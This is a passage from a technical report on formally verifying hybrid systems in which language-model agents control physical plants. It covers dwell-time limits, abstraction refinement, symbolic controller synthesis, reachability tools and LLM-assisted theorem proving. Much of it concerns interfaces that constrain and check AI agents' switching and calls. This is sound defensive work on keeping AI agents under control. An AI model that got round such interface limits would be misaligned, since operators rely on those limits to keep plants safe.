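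In another test, the agent retuned, switched and acted late at the same time. In one run, 0.217 per second of the budget remained, and the plant settled. The other run exceeded the budget by 4.66 per second, and the plant diverged. Retuning alone used 2.8 per second in that run, more than four times the whole budget. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the remaining budget a reliable early indicator of instability, but two runs so far from zero can't establish that. A negative value means only that the theorem doesn't guarantee stability.

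### Hysteresis

Hysteresis, which requires a minimum change before the system can switch back, can also space out an agent's switches. Suppose ordinary software predicts how far a temperature would end up from its target under controller A and under controller B. The score is B's predicted error minus A's. The agent switches to A when the score reaches +3 °C and to B when it reaches −3 °C, and otherwise keeps the current controller. If the score can change by at most 2 °C per second, crossing the 6 °C between thresholds takes at least three seconds, so switches are at least three seconds apart.

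Eslami and Yu proved that, in general, if the thresholds are +h and −h and the score changes by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches. An engineer can choose h so that this interval exceeds the required dwell time. For the plant in the table, a dwell time of three seconds is enough when there is no delay. With a delay of three seconds, h has to be more than 3.47 °C.

Varying latency can bring switches closer together than the decisions that cause them. If decisions to switch come three seconds apart, and one takes three seconds to reach the plant but the next takes only one, those two switches happen one second apart. The average interval is still three seconds, because each delay moves only its own switch. A theorem about average dwell time therefore still applies, with a slightly larger chatter bound.

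The proof requires a score that changes smoothly. A language model's own rating of two controllers doesn't qualify, because it can reverse sharply after a small change in the prompt. With such ratings, the interface can limit switching instead. It starts with N₀ permits, uses one for each switch and adds one every τₐ seconds, up to a maximum of N₀. This enforces the average dwell time for any agent. An emergency switch to a fixed backup controller can be exempt if the backup then stays in charge, because this adds only one switch.

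Hespanha and Morse analysed a form of hysteresis for more than two controllers. Their supervisor has a model of the plant for each controller and keeps a running total of each model's squared prediction errors, with old errors fading at a rate λ. It switches only when the total for the controller in use is at least 1 + h times the lowest total. With m controllers, this gives an average dwell time of ln(1 + h)/(2λm), although individual intervals between switches can be shorter.

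Goujon applied this formula to the agents that run a company's computer systems. With eight controllers, h = 10% and λ = 0.0005 per second, the average dwell time is about 12 seconds. Raising it to five minutes would require an h of about 1,000%. In October 2026 he warned that for agents the formula gives only an order of magnitude, not a proof, because nobody has shown that an agent meets the assumptions about the supervisor and its plant. His warning is about the hysteresis formula, but the same caution applies to ln ν/γ wherever γ and ν are guesses.

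### The premises

The theorem requires all the modes to be stable at the same target. If one controller aims for 60 °C and another for 62 °C, the first Lyapunov function is zero at 60 °C while the second is positive there, so no finite jump factor can relate the two. At best, the plant settles into a range of temperatures. The theorem also doesn't apply to the tank, because the level has no resting point whether the valve is open or closed. If an agent writes a new controller that is unstable, waiting longer between switches makes things worse.

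The theorem of Eslami and Yu also assumes that the system has no Zeno executions, in which infinitely many jumps occur in a finite time. A limit on the average dwell time prevents this only for the switches it counts, not for the plant's other jumps. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent keeps to the limit. The agent with two tanks and one hose violates it, so the theorem doesn't apply to that agent.

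The premise about the constants may be the hardest to satisfy. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that bounding the effects of adaptation and delay may be difficult when a language model makes the decisions. They also leave out misunderstood messages, which could trigger a switch or a change of goal. Du and Chan observe that proofs for learned controllers usually assume bounded outputs that change only slightly when the input changes slightly, and that language models have neither property. They call the lack of stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop the field's main open problem.

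An interface can enforce some of the limits, whatever the model does. It can cap the speed of retuning, discard calls that arrive too late and refuse switches that come too soon. But γ, ν, β and the sensitivities L_θ and L_d depend on the plant and its controllers, so someone has to know how the plant and controllers behave. Chekan and colleagues developed an algorithm that estimates the necessary dwell times from measurements when the dynamics are unknown. It works for linear plants with random noise, and limits how large the state is on average from one switch to the next, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit that holds in every run.

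A waiting period can make a plant unsafe. If the interface blocked the tank's valve from moving for 30 seconds after each switch, and an agent opened the valve at 60 cm, the level could rise by as much as 90 cm before the agent could close it, and the tank would overflow. The waiting rule therefore belongs in the hybrid automaton, as a clock and a guard on every switch, before anyone checks whether the plant is safe.

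## Abstraction and refinement: checking a simpler model first

Latency, failed calls and waiting rules make a hybrid automaton more realistic but harder to check. Verification programs therefore often start with an abstraction, a simpler model that can do everything the original can, and perhaps more. If the abstraction can't reach an unsafe state, neither can the original. Most abstractions have finitely many states, so a program can search every state, even if the original belongs to an undecidable class.

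### How closely the two models must match

A simulation relation makes "can do everything the original can" precise. It pairs each state of the original with one or more partners in the abstraction, under three conditions:

1. Every starting state of the original has a partner among the abstraction's starting states.
2. If the original can step from s to s′, the abstraction can step from any partner of s to some partner of s′.
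3. Every partner of an unsafe state counts as unsafe.

If the original had an unsafe run, the abstraction could start at a partner of the first state and follow the run step by step, so it would end in an unsafe state too. A safe abstraction therefore proves that the original is safe. Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues (2003), in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, point out that an abstraction can be unsafe even when the original is safe. An unsafe run of the abstraction may use a step that the original can't take at that point, which makes the run a spurious counterexample.

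For example, suppose one abstract state covers every level from 60 to 100 cm while the tank's valve is open. If the valve will close in one second, a level of 99 cm can still rise past 100 cm, but a level of 61 cm can't. Because both levels are in the same abstract state, the abstraction has to allow an overflow even after a run that arrived at 61 cm.

A bisimulation also requires the original system to be able to match each step of the abstraction from every original state paired with the current abstract state. No abstract state may be paired with both safe and unsafe states. Every unsafe run of the abstraction then corresponds to a real one. Alur and Dill's clock regions have this property, so searching them determines whether a timed automaton can reach an unsafe state. But if reachability is undecidable for a class of systems, no program can construct a finite bisimulation for every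 system in it.

Exact matching is also a poor fit for physical measurements. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, call exact relations "restrictive and not robust" for continuous systems. They developed approximate versions, which let the measured values of paired states differ by up to a tolerance ε, as long as each system can keep matching the other within ε. With ε = 0, this is ordinary bisimulation, as they note in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*.

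| Relation | If the abstraction is safe | If the abstraction has an unsafe run |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The original is safe | No conclusion |
| Bisimulation | The original is safe | The original is unsafe |
| Approximate bisimulation | The original is safe if the abstraction stays more than ε from the unsafe states | The original is unsafe if the run goes more than ε past the limit |

According to *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016), a program can construct a finite approximate bisimulation for plants that have incremental input-to-state stability. Roughly, this property requires the states of two copies of the plant to converge when both receive the same commands. Two identical heaters at the same power do this, but a tank that starts 10 cm fuller than an identical one can stay 10 cm fuller when their valves move together. The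 rest of this section therefore uses simulation rather than bisimulation for the tank.

### The refinement loop

A coarse abstraction is quick to search but tends to produce spurious counterexamples. Counterexample-guided refinement uses each of them to decide where the abstraction needs more detail. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) applied the method to finite systems, including a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code. In 2003, two groups independently extended it to hybrid systems: Clarke's, and Alur, Dang and Ivančić, in *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*. The loop has four steps:

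1. Build a coarse finite abstraction.
2. Search it for a path to an unsafe state. If there is none, stop: the original is safe.
3. Test the path on the continuous dynamics, by computing which states the plant can really reach at each step along it. If some of them are unsafe at the end, stop: the original is unsafe.
4. If the set becomes empty on the way, the path is spurious. Split abstract states on the path to separate what the plant can reach from what it can't, delete the impossible step, and go back to step 2.

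The quick tank, with T = 4, L = 1 and S = 60, needs two rounds of refinement. The first abstraction cuts the level at 20, 60 and 100 cm and records whether the valve is open. This gives eight states, two of them for levels above 100 cm. A search finds this path:

closed, 60–100 → closed, 20–60 → open, 20–60 → open, 60–100 → overflow.

We can test the path by following it with the real rates. This gives the levels calculated earlier, which stay just under 75 cm with the valve open, so the path is spurious.

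The test suggests a new cut at 75 cm. The refinement also adds the clock for the time since the last reading, so that each step of the abstraction covers exactly the four seconds between two readings. Without the clock, nothing in the abstraction would limit how long the valve stays open, and the level could still go from 60–75 to 75–100 and then overflow. The clock alone wouldn't be enough, since a reading of 99 cm with the valve open leads to an overflow before the valve can close. Adding both removes the overflow. If the valve is open and the reading is below 60 cm, the next reading is below 72 cm, and from any reading below 75 cm the level peaks below 78 cm.

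The second search finds a path to the lower limit. With the valve closed, a reading between 20 and 60 cm could be 21 cm, and the level would then fall below 20 before the valve opened. On the real tank, the lowest reading with the valve closed is 44. A cut at 40 cm removes this path too, and the third search finds only five reachable states:

| At a reading | Levels before the next reading (cm) | Possible states at the next reading |
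|---|---|---|
| Closed, 60–75 | 44–75 | Closed, 40–60 or 60–75 |
| Closed, 40–60 | 36–67 | Open, 20–40, 40–60 or 60–75 |
| Open, 20–40 | 20–52 | Open, 20–40 or 40–60 |
| Open, 40–60 | 40–72 | Open, 40–60 or 60–75 |
| Open, 60–75 | 49–78 | Closed, 40–60 or 60–75 |

The abstraction shows that the level stays between 20 and 78 cm. The exact range is 40 to 75 cm, but the wider range is enough to prove that the tank is safe.

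A mistake in the abstraction can invalidate a proof of this kind. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists four typical mistakes: leaving out part of the state space, leaving out possible steps, deleting odd-looking behaviour without proving it impossible, and translating the safety property wrongly. Omitting the middle column from the table would be an example of the fourth. If the valve is open at a reading of 99 cm and the agent calls for it to close, the level can peak at 102 cm and fall below 97 cm by the next reading, so checking only the readings would miss the overflow.

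### What the first programs achieved

Clarke and colleagues tested their program on a car that drives along a road beside a canal. The controller detects only when the car crosses the edge of the road, and then steers it back. Their first abstraction had eight states and ignored the flows and guards. The program found three paths into the canal and showed that all of them were spurious.

Step 3 took most of the computing time, so they tried to speed it up. The proof took 185 seconds with a precise method alone and 69 seconds when the program tried a rough, fast method first. It took 20 seconds when the program began by testing short pieces of a path, since one impossible piece rules out every path that contains it. For an adaptive cruise control system with nonlinear flows, the version that began with short pieces needed 43 seconds and an abstraction with 15 states, while CheckMate, an existing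 verifier, took 728 seconds.

Programs can rarely compute reachable sets exactly, so step 3 usually relies on over-approximations, which can include states the plant can't reach. A "safe" answer is still correct, but the program may fail to recognize a spurious path. Proving that an accident is real requires a set that contains only states the plant can reach. If even tight over-approximations can't rule out a path, Clarke and colleagues advise redesigning the system to give it a larger safety margin, whether or not the path is real.

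The program of Alur and colleagues uses predicate abstraction. A predicate is a yes-or-no condition on the continuous quantities, such as x ≥ 60. An abstract state consists of a mode and the answers to all k predicates, so there are at most 2^k abstract states per mode. When a path fails at some step, the states the plant can reach at that point don't overlap with the states from which the next step is possible, and the program searches for new predicates that separate the two sets. Finding the smallest number of predicates that do this can be intractable, so at each stage the program picks the one that separates the most.

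On a thermostat with a timer, the program found three spurious paths and added 19 predicates, for a total of 28. The final abstraction had 358 reachable states. A person could have reduced this to ten predicates and 35 states by adding a single predicate that compares the timer with zero. The program did propose a similar predicate in its first round, among others that mixed time and temperature. The researchers had also switched off a faster test to demonstrate the general method, so the comparison overstates the advantage of choosing the predicate by hand. Still, an engineer who knows why a plant is safe can save the program a lot of work, as the clock did in the tank example.

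### Why the loop may never stop

The refinement loop cannot always stop with the right answer, because reachability is undecidable for some classes of systems. Alur and colleagues proved that their method eliminates any particular spurious path after finitely many refinements. But other spurious paths can keep replacing it forever, and *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) notes that these may have a different length.

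Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter. Starting from the string MI, a player may add U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The question is whether these moves can ever produce MU. If the program splits states according to exactly which strings are reachable, the loop never ends. To settle the question, someone has to think of a coarser grouping, such as sorting the strings by the remainder when the number of I's is divided by 3. The remainder starts at 1, and each move either leaves it unchanged or doubles it modulo 3, so it is never 0. MU has no I's, so its remainder is 0 and the player can't reach it.

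The loop can also become too slow to be useful. Peper and colleagues divide each of a vehicle's three quantities into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. With ten quantities, the same grid would have ten billion. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, proved that some of this growth is unavoidable no matter how one chooses the cells. For a plant with n quantities, no inputs and no randomness, the average squared error of an abstraction with N cells is at least a constant times N^(−2/n). Halving the root-mean-square error therefore multiplies the minimum number of cells allowed by this bound by 2^n, which is 8 for three quantities and 1,024 for ten.

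The bound applies to average accuracy over the whole state space, but a safety proof may need accuracy in only a few places. Counterexample-guided refinement adds detail only along paths that appear unsafe, which is why 15 states were enough for the cruise control. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) likewise uses cells of different sizes to get smaller abstractions than a uniform grid allows.

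The number of modes also multiplies as components are combined. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 combinations of positions, before counting the phases of the agent that controls them. In *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems*, Kundu, Sarkar and Ray (2025) avoid building the combined automaton. Their program, SAT-REACH, searches for a path through the separate components and computes continuous behaviour only along that path. However, it covers only runs of bounded length.

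### Replacing complicated flows region by region

An abstraction can also keep continuous time and simplify only the flows, which is called hybridization. Suppose a temperature falls from 10 to 5 degrees at a rate per second equal to its current value. The rate is always between 5 and 10 degrees per second, so a rectangular automaton can use this interval instead of the exact law. The real drop takes 0.69 seconds, while the simplified model allows 0.5 to 1 second. Cutting the temperature range into two equal regions, each with its own interval of rates, narrows this to 0.58 to 0.83 seconds, and using four regions narrows it to 0.63 to 0.76 seconds.

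*Hybridization based CEGAR for Hybrid Automata with Affine Dynamics* (Roohi, Prabhakar and Viswanathan, 2016) combines hybridization with counterexample-guided refinement in a program called HARE. HARE starts with one region per mode and splits a region whenever its rate bounds are loose enough to allow a spurious path. The abstraction is easy to build because HARE needs only the lowest and highest rates in each region. However, it is harder to search than a finite abstraction. It is a rectangular automaton that isn't initialized, so a single search may never end.

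HARE also lets a run switch between neighbouring regions at any moment, which adds Zeno executions to the abstraction. The abstraction still contains every run of the original, so these additions can't make the check miss an accident.

Roohi and colleagues published results for 14 examples, ten of which HARE proved safe. A satellite model with 1,296 modes took 2 seconds, while a navigation model with 33 took 29 seconds, so the number of modes is a poor guide to difficulty. HSolver, which uses finite abstractions, accepts a wider range of flows than HARE, but in every case it either exceeded ten minutes or couldn't handle the model. HARE's proofs of safety are more reliable than its warnings because it stops as soon as a path passes an over-approximate test, which means some of the accidents it reports may be spurious.

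### Claims about what eventually happens

Some requirements concern what must happen, such as "the level always returns to above 40 cm". Engineers write them in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Abstractions often fail to prove such requirements. In the table for the tank, "open, 20–40" can follow itself, so the abstraction has a run that stays there forever. The real level rises by at least 4 cm between readings, so it leaves that range after at most five readings. Peper and colleagues call this a spurious self-loop. It doesn't invalidate the safety proof, but a program may delete it only with a proof that the plant leaves that state.

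Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri (2026), in *VeriLHyS*, present a program that finds many such proofs automatically. It builds a coarse abstraction that records only the mode and which regions contain the current state. It then looks for functions whose values must keep falling while a mode lasts, as the level does while the valve is closed, and adds flow enclosures and barriers, which the next section explains. The program expresses each result in temporal logic, for example "either the mode changes or the plant leaves this region for good". A model checker then tests whether every run of the abstraction that satisfies all these statements also has the required property, and the program returns "True" or "Unknown".

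The hardest published example was a vehicle that moves through 25 modes and must always return to a certain region. The proof used 37 regions, 14 of them supplied by hand, and 222 statements. It took almost seven hours, 98% of it for the final model check. Battista and colleagues report only successful proofs in the paper and list the failures on their website as open challenges, so the published results don't show how often the program succeeds on a new plant.

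VeriLHyS requires a single differential equation for each mode, so it can't directly represent a tank whose rates are known only to within an interval. It also checks only runs that last forever. The model with two tanks and one hose has no such runs, so VeriLHyS treats any claim about it as true.

### From checking a controller to building one

So far, the tank's agent has followed a fixed rule. If it is instead allowed to make any call, the first path to overflow can actually happen, so no refinement can remove it. The engineer has to forbid some calls and can use the abstraction to work out which ones.

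Symbolic control, also called abstraction-based controller design, does this systematically. The abstraction lists, for each state and each call, every state that could follow. A program then works backwards from danger:

1. Forbid every call that could lead to an unsafe level before the next reading.
2. Mark a state as lost if all its calls are forbidden.
3. Forbid every call that could lead to a lost state, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

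The remaining states form the winning set, from which some choice of calls keeps the plant safe whatever the plant does. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) describes how to extend this to requirements in temporal logic. The program pairs each abstract state with a state of a second automaton that tracks progress on the requirement.

A simulation relation isn't quite enough here. *CSymPlan* (2026), which applies symbolic control to robot arms, requires the abstraction to permit only calls that are possible on the plant and to include every state that could follow them. Including extra successor states only makes the controller more cautious, but permitting an extra call could make it rely on something the plant can't do.

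For the quick tank, suppose the abstraction cuts the level at 20, 24, 40, 85, 97 and 100 cm. Working backwards gives these permitted calls:

| Reading (cm) | Valve closed | Valve open |
|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | None is safe | Keep open |
| 24–40 | Open | Keep open |
| 40–85 | Either | Either |
| 85–97 | Keep closed | Close |
| 97–100 | Keep closed | None is safe |

This is the interface from the start of the report. The two lost states don't matter if the tank starts outside them, because the permitted calls never lead into them. The calculation used only the plant, the timing and the list of possible calls, with no information about the language model.

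Without the cuts at 24 and 97 cm, a closed valve with a reading of 20–40 cm is a lost state, because the reading could be 20. Keeping the valve closed at 40–85 cm could lead there, so the program forbids it, and further rounds forbid every other call. The winning set is then empty, even though the tank is easy to keep safe. So an empty winning set may mean only that the abstraction is too coarse. For plants with finitely many possible commands, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) gives an algorithm that can also identify states from which no permitted controller can reach a target safely. For those states, an engineer should change the equipment or the list of commands, since a finer abstraction wouldn't help.

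Language models can also help to set up the calculation. In *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications*, Bayat, Abate and colleagues (2025) had one model translate a task from ordinary language into input for a symbolic control program, and a second model check the translation. This method solved 80% of tasks that involved reaching a target while avoiding obstacles, compared with 20% when a language model tackled them directly. The guarantee covers only the translated task, so if both models miss an obstacle mentioned in the original description, the program may produce a controller that hits it.

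## Proving safety without computing the exact reachable set

Finite abstractions divide the plant's states into pieces and search them. Two other techniques keep the states continuous and replace the exact reachable set with a larger set that is easier to describe. In the first, a program follows the differential equations step by step to compute a flow enclosure, a set that contains every trajectory. This takes little insight but usually covers only a limited time. The second technique covers unlimited time, but someone has to find an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every flow and jump preserves. A program then checks the proposed invariant.

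### Following the flow with simple shapes

The exact set of states that a flow can reach often has no simple description. In *Approximate Computation of Reach Sets in Hybrid Systems*, Ravi and Shyamasundar therefore enclose it in a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that a computer can store. The program starts with a polyhedron around the starting states, works out where the flow can take the states inside it in a short time step, encloses the result in a new polyhedron, and repeats. If none of the polyhedra contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for the period covered.

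Each shape also has to enclose the excess from the previous one, so errors accumulate. Suppose two quantities circle around their targets (x′ = y and y′ = −x) and the starting states form a square. The real set is always a square of the same size, which turns as it moves. If the program can store only upright boxes, the box around the tilted square is 1.41 times as wide after an eighth of a turn. After eight such steps, a full turn, it is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps make this worse. With one-degree steps, the box is about 480 times as wide after a full turn.

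Other shapes reduce this problem:

- A zonotope consists of all the points one can reach from a centre by moving some distance along each of several line segments. A linear flow turns one zonotope into another with no excess. Disturbances add segments at every step, so programs have to merge some of them, which adds a little excess.
- A support function gives the furthest extent of the set in any chosen direction. If the safety property limits a single quantity, the program needs only one or two directions.
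- A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains its error. It can follow the curved sets that nonlinear flows produce.

In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) work through one step of a Taylor model for the flow x′ = x², where x starts at some value z between 1 and 1.25 and the step lasts 1/8 of a second. The polynomial z + z²t approximates x. The program starts with a trial bound of 0.125 on the polynomial's error in either direction. Assuming this bound holds, it calculates bounds on x², integrates them over the step, and gets an error between −0.047 and 0.082. Since this range lies inside the trial interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true error is within the trial bound. If the range didn't lie inside, the program could try a larger interval or a shorter step.

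### How the tools perform

Developers compare their verification tools on shared problems every year in ARCH-COMP, a competition without rankings. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for linear flows, for which developers entered two tools, CORA and JuliaReach. The largest problem either tool solved was a model of heat spreading through a block, with 125,000 temperatures. CORA solved it in 20 minutes using support functions, which suit a question about the temperature at one point. Neither tool solved a version with a million temperatures.

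Nonlinear flows are harder. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) includes an enzyme model with seven quantities, which the tools had to follow for 20 time units. The table shows how the final uncertainty in one quantity depended on the initial uncertainty in all seven.

| Tool | Time, start ±0.01 (s) | Final width | Time, start ±0.1 (s) | Final width |
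|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariadne | 24 | 0.004 | 299 | 0.21 |
| CORA | 9.3 | 0.004 | 248 | 0.060 |
| DynIbex | 12 | 0.01 | 1,820 | 2.07 |
| JuliaReach | 1.1 | 0.003 | 0.9 | 0.031 |

When the starting ranges were made ten times wider, JuliaReach's final range grew about tenfold, but DynIbex's grew about 200-fold, even though DynIbex's developers had split the starting set 64 times. Much of the width of DynIbex's range is therefore the method's own error, not real uncertainty about the enzymes. The shape used to represent sets is only one reason for such differences. *Verse* (2026) describes a tool that uses boxes yet was faster and more precise than CORA and JuliaReach on several nonlinear benchmarks.

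Experts often tune their tools for each benchmark, which most users couldn't do. Althoff and colleagues therefore generated six random linear problems that the developers hadn't seen. CORA solved all six, the largest of which had 5,000 quantities, while JuliaReach solved three, with up to 100 quantities.

### Jumps and time limits

When an enclosure reaches a guard, some of its states may jump while others don't, and those that jump may do so at different times. The program has to either follow each case separately, which increases the number of sets, or merge them into one larger shape, which adds error. One of the linear benchmarks is a spacecraft that approaches a target and may abort the approach. After an abort, it drifts without control and must not hit the target. The table shows how the computing time depends on when the abort can happen.

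| Time of the abort (minutes) | CORA (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 120 | 10.9 | 1.2 |
| 120–125 | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| 120–145 | 27.4 | 1.8 |
| 50–150 | 120 | not solved |
| 0–240 | 239 | not solved |

In the nonlinear version, Ariadne couldn't finish because it had no way to merge the sets, and their number grew too large.

Uncertain timing matters more here than the number of jumps. A model of an electric brake jumps 1,001 times in a tenth of a second, at almost exactly regular intervals. JuliaReach checked it in 0.17 seconds and CORA in 32 seconds. A language model's tool calls are more like the spacecraft's abort, because their latency can vary by many seconds.

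An enclosure normally covers only the time that the program has stepped through. But if all the states at some later moment lie inside a set the program has already followed, in the same mode, everything that can happen next is already covered. Althoff and colleagues report using CORA in this way for a platoon of three vehicles that sometimes lose contact with one another. They enlarged the set of states at 50 seconds by 1% and showed that the platoon re-enters this larger set, which proves that the vehicles keep their minimum distance forever. The calculation took 162 seconds. This method can't work if the errors in the enclosure grow faster than the plant settles.

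### Invariants for unlimited time

An invariant needs no steps through time. To prove safety, a condition has to pass four checks:

1. It holds in every starting state.
2. If it holds when a flow begins, it holds for as long as the flow lasts.
3. If it holds before a jump, it holds afterwards.
4. It excludes every unsafe state.

The quick tank from earlier sections, with T = 4, L = 1 and a threshold of 60 cm, shows why a true statement may still fail. Its level always stays between 40 and 75 cm, but this condition alone doesn't pass the second check. It allows a state in which the valve is open and the level is 75 cm, and from there the level would rise further. No run reaches that state, but the condition doesn't rule it out. A stronger condition also uses the valve, the agent's latest call and the clock c, which counts the seconds since the last reading:

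| Valve | Latest call | Condition on the level x |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Close | 60 − 4c ≤ x < 75 |
| Closed | Open, still pending | 44 − 4c ≤ x < 60 |
| Open | Open | 40 ≤ x < 60 + 3c |
| Open | Close, still pending | 60 ≤ x < 72 + 3c |

At the start, the level is 60 cm, the valve is closed and a reading is due, so c = 4 and the first row requires a level of at least 44. While the valve is closed, the lower limits fall at 4 cm/s, as fast as the water can drain. While it is open, the upper limits rise at 3 cm/s, as fast as the tank can fill. The flows therefore preserve every row.

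One jump is a reading taken with the valve closed, when the level is at least 44 and below 75. If the level is 60 or more, the agent calls for the valve to stay closed, and the first row holds with c = 0. If it is lower, the agent calls for the valve to open, and the second row holds. When the call to open takes effect a second later, the level is at least 40 and below 60, as the third row requires. The jumps from the open valve work the same way. A pending call lasts at most one second, so no row allows a level below 40 or above 75, and the tank stays safe indefinitely.

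The third row allows a reading of 40 cm with the valve open, although the lowest that occurs is 43 cm. An invariant may include unreachable states as long as those states are safe and the invariant still passes all four checks. Like any safety proof, a proof by invariant does not cover what happens after a Zeno time.

For nonlinear plants, an invariant often takes the form of a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that is zero or negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. B must not rise along the flow, and no jump may take it from zero or below to a positive value. B therefore never becomes positive, so the plant never reaches an unsafe state.

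Mode 2 of the switching example had the rates x′ = −x + 100y and y′ = −10x − y. Suppose it starts at (0, 1), never switches, and must keep x below 4. The function B = x² + 10y² − 10 is zero at the start and at least 6 wherever x is 4 or more. Its rate of change is 2x·x′ + 20y·y′. The xy terms cancel, leaving −2x² − 20y², which is never positive. B therefore never rises above zero, so x can never exceed √10, or about 3.2. This B is the Lyapunov function of mode 2 minus a constant, so a function that proves stability can also prove safety.

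PRoTECT, a tool that Geretti and colleagues tested, searches for polynomial barriers automatically. It requires certain polynomials to be sums of squares, so that they can't be negative, and uses an optimization program to look for suitable coefficients. It found a barrier for the enzyme model in 4.4 seconds, and the result holds for unlimited time, though the benchmark required only 20 time units. But PRoTECT can't yet handle changes of mode, and its barrier for another benchmark, a pair of coupled oscillators, is valid only up to a numerical tolerance.

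### Differential dynamic logic and KeYmaera X

Differential dynamic logic, the formal language behind one of the 2026 completeness theorems, lets an engineer state a claim about a hybrid system in a single formula. Here is one for a tank whose interface lets the agent fill only at 85 cm or below and drain only at 40 cm or above:

`20 ≤ x ≤ 100 → [((?x ≤ 85; v := 3 ∪ ?x ≥ 40; v := −4); t := 0; {x′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 5})*] 20 ≤ x ≤ 100`

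The question marks indicate guards, and ∪ gives the agent a choice between filling at 3 cm/s and draining at 4 cm/s. The part in braces is the flow, which can stop at any moment up to five seconds. The star repeats everything in the round brackets any number of times. Square brackets mean that what follows is true after every possible run. The formula therefore means that if the level starts between 20 and 100 cm, it stays there, whatever the agent chooses and however often. Because the flow can stop at any moment, this also covers the time between decisions.

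The proof uses 20 ≤ x ≤ 100 as a loop invariant. Each round preserves it by the same arithmetic as for the earlier interface. Abou El Wafa and Platzer also explain the angle brackets ⟨ and ⟩, which mean that at least one run leads to the stated result.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for this logic. Users can guide it with a tactic, a script that lists the proof steps. It can reason with symbols in place of numbers, which sometimes gives it a large advantage. In one of Geretti and colleagues' benchmarks, three chemicals turn into one another and the sum of their concentrations should stay constant. For each choice of reaction rates, four enclosure tools took between 25 seconds and almost two hours to show that the sum was nearly constant for 40 seconds. KeYmaera X proved in 0.2 seconds that the sum is exactly constant forever, for all reaction rates, because the three rates of change add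 up to zero. However, the enclosures also give information about each chemical separately, and this proof does not.

The prover did much worse on other benchmarks. For a simplified version of the coupled oscillators, it needed 54 million proof steps to cover the first 0.1 of 7 time units, and it had no proof for the spacecraft. Finding an invariant often requires an expert. A third *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), on theorem proving, distinguishes three levels of human help: none, hints, and a complete script.

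### A language model that writes the proofs

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, in place of the expert. The model first identifies from the formula who controls which action and which modes the system has. It then proposes a tactic, which KeYmaera X runs. If the proof fails, the model uses the prover's output to write a summary of its findings and what to try next. The next proposal starts from this summary.

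Kabra and colleagues prepared five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X could prove with its existing automation. An agent that received the full list of earlier tactics and their outcomes proved two. Because this list was long and contained little useful information, the researchers introduced summaries, and the version of the agent that used them proved all five.

Each case had a budget of $24 for model calls, divided between two sets of four parallel runs. A set stopped as soon as one of its runs found a proof. Nine of the ten sets found one. The first set for the predator-prey case spent its $12 without finding a proof, and the second set then found one for $3.60.

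| Case study | What must be true | Proof, both sets | Control synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey | Both populations stay above a minimum | $15.60 | $2.80 |
| Train | It stops before the end of its permitted track | $12.20 | $5.50 |
| Chemical reaction | The temperature stays below a limit | $5.70 | $0.70 |
| Reactor coolant | It absorbs enough heat in time without using too much coolant | $12.70 | unsolved at $10 |
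| Coupled oscillators | The sum of their positions stays below a limit | $8.80 | $0.70 |

A human expert needed three days to prove the coolant case, while each set of runs finished it in under 50 minutes. That is a single anecdote, and five problems that the researchers designed themselves can't establish how often the method would succeed on a new plant. The cases also differ in difficulty. For the oscillators, the formula requires only that safe starting values exist, and setting all positions and speeds to zero is enough because then nothing moves.

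The chemical reaction is the closest example to an AI agent with unknown behaviour, because the proof has to hold even if the controller switches the reaction on and off in any pattern. Suppose each unit of a chemical that reacts raises the temperature by 2 degrees, and the tank starts at 40 degrees with 30 units. The temperature plus twice the remaining amount is then always 100. The amount can't be negative, so the temperature can never exceed 100 degrees. This limit depends on the starting amount of chemical, which the controller can't change.

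Kabra and colleagues also used the model to help with synthesis, which produces a rule for the controller instead of a proof that a safe strategy exists. Their program works backwards from the goal to find the condition that must hold before each step. It calculates the easy conditions directly. For loops, flows and choices, the model guesses the condition and a prover checks it. If the check fails, the model chooses between attempting a harder proof and revising an earlier guess. The program solved four of the five cases, with four runs and ten dollars for each. Without those two ways of recovering from a failed check, it solved two. An earlier synthesis tool solved none.

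### Predators, prey and unlimited time

In the first case study, a forest department has to keep predators and prey above minimum numbers. It can release more of either, but only at intervals whose length it can't predict. With x for the prey and y for the predators, the populations change according to

x′ = ax − bxy and y′ = dxy − gy,

where a, b, d and g are positive constants. Both rates are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b, so populations with these values stay there. The proof requires this equilibrium to be at or above the minimum numbers.

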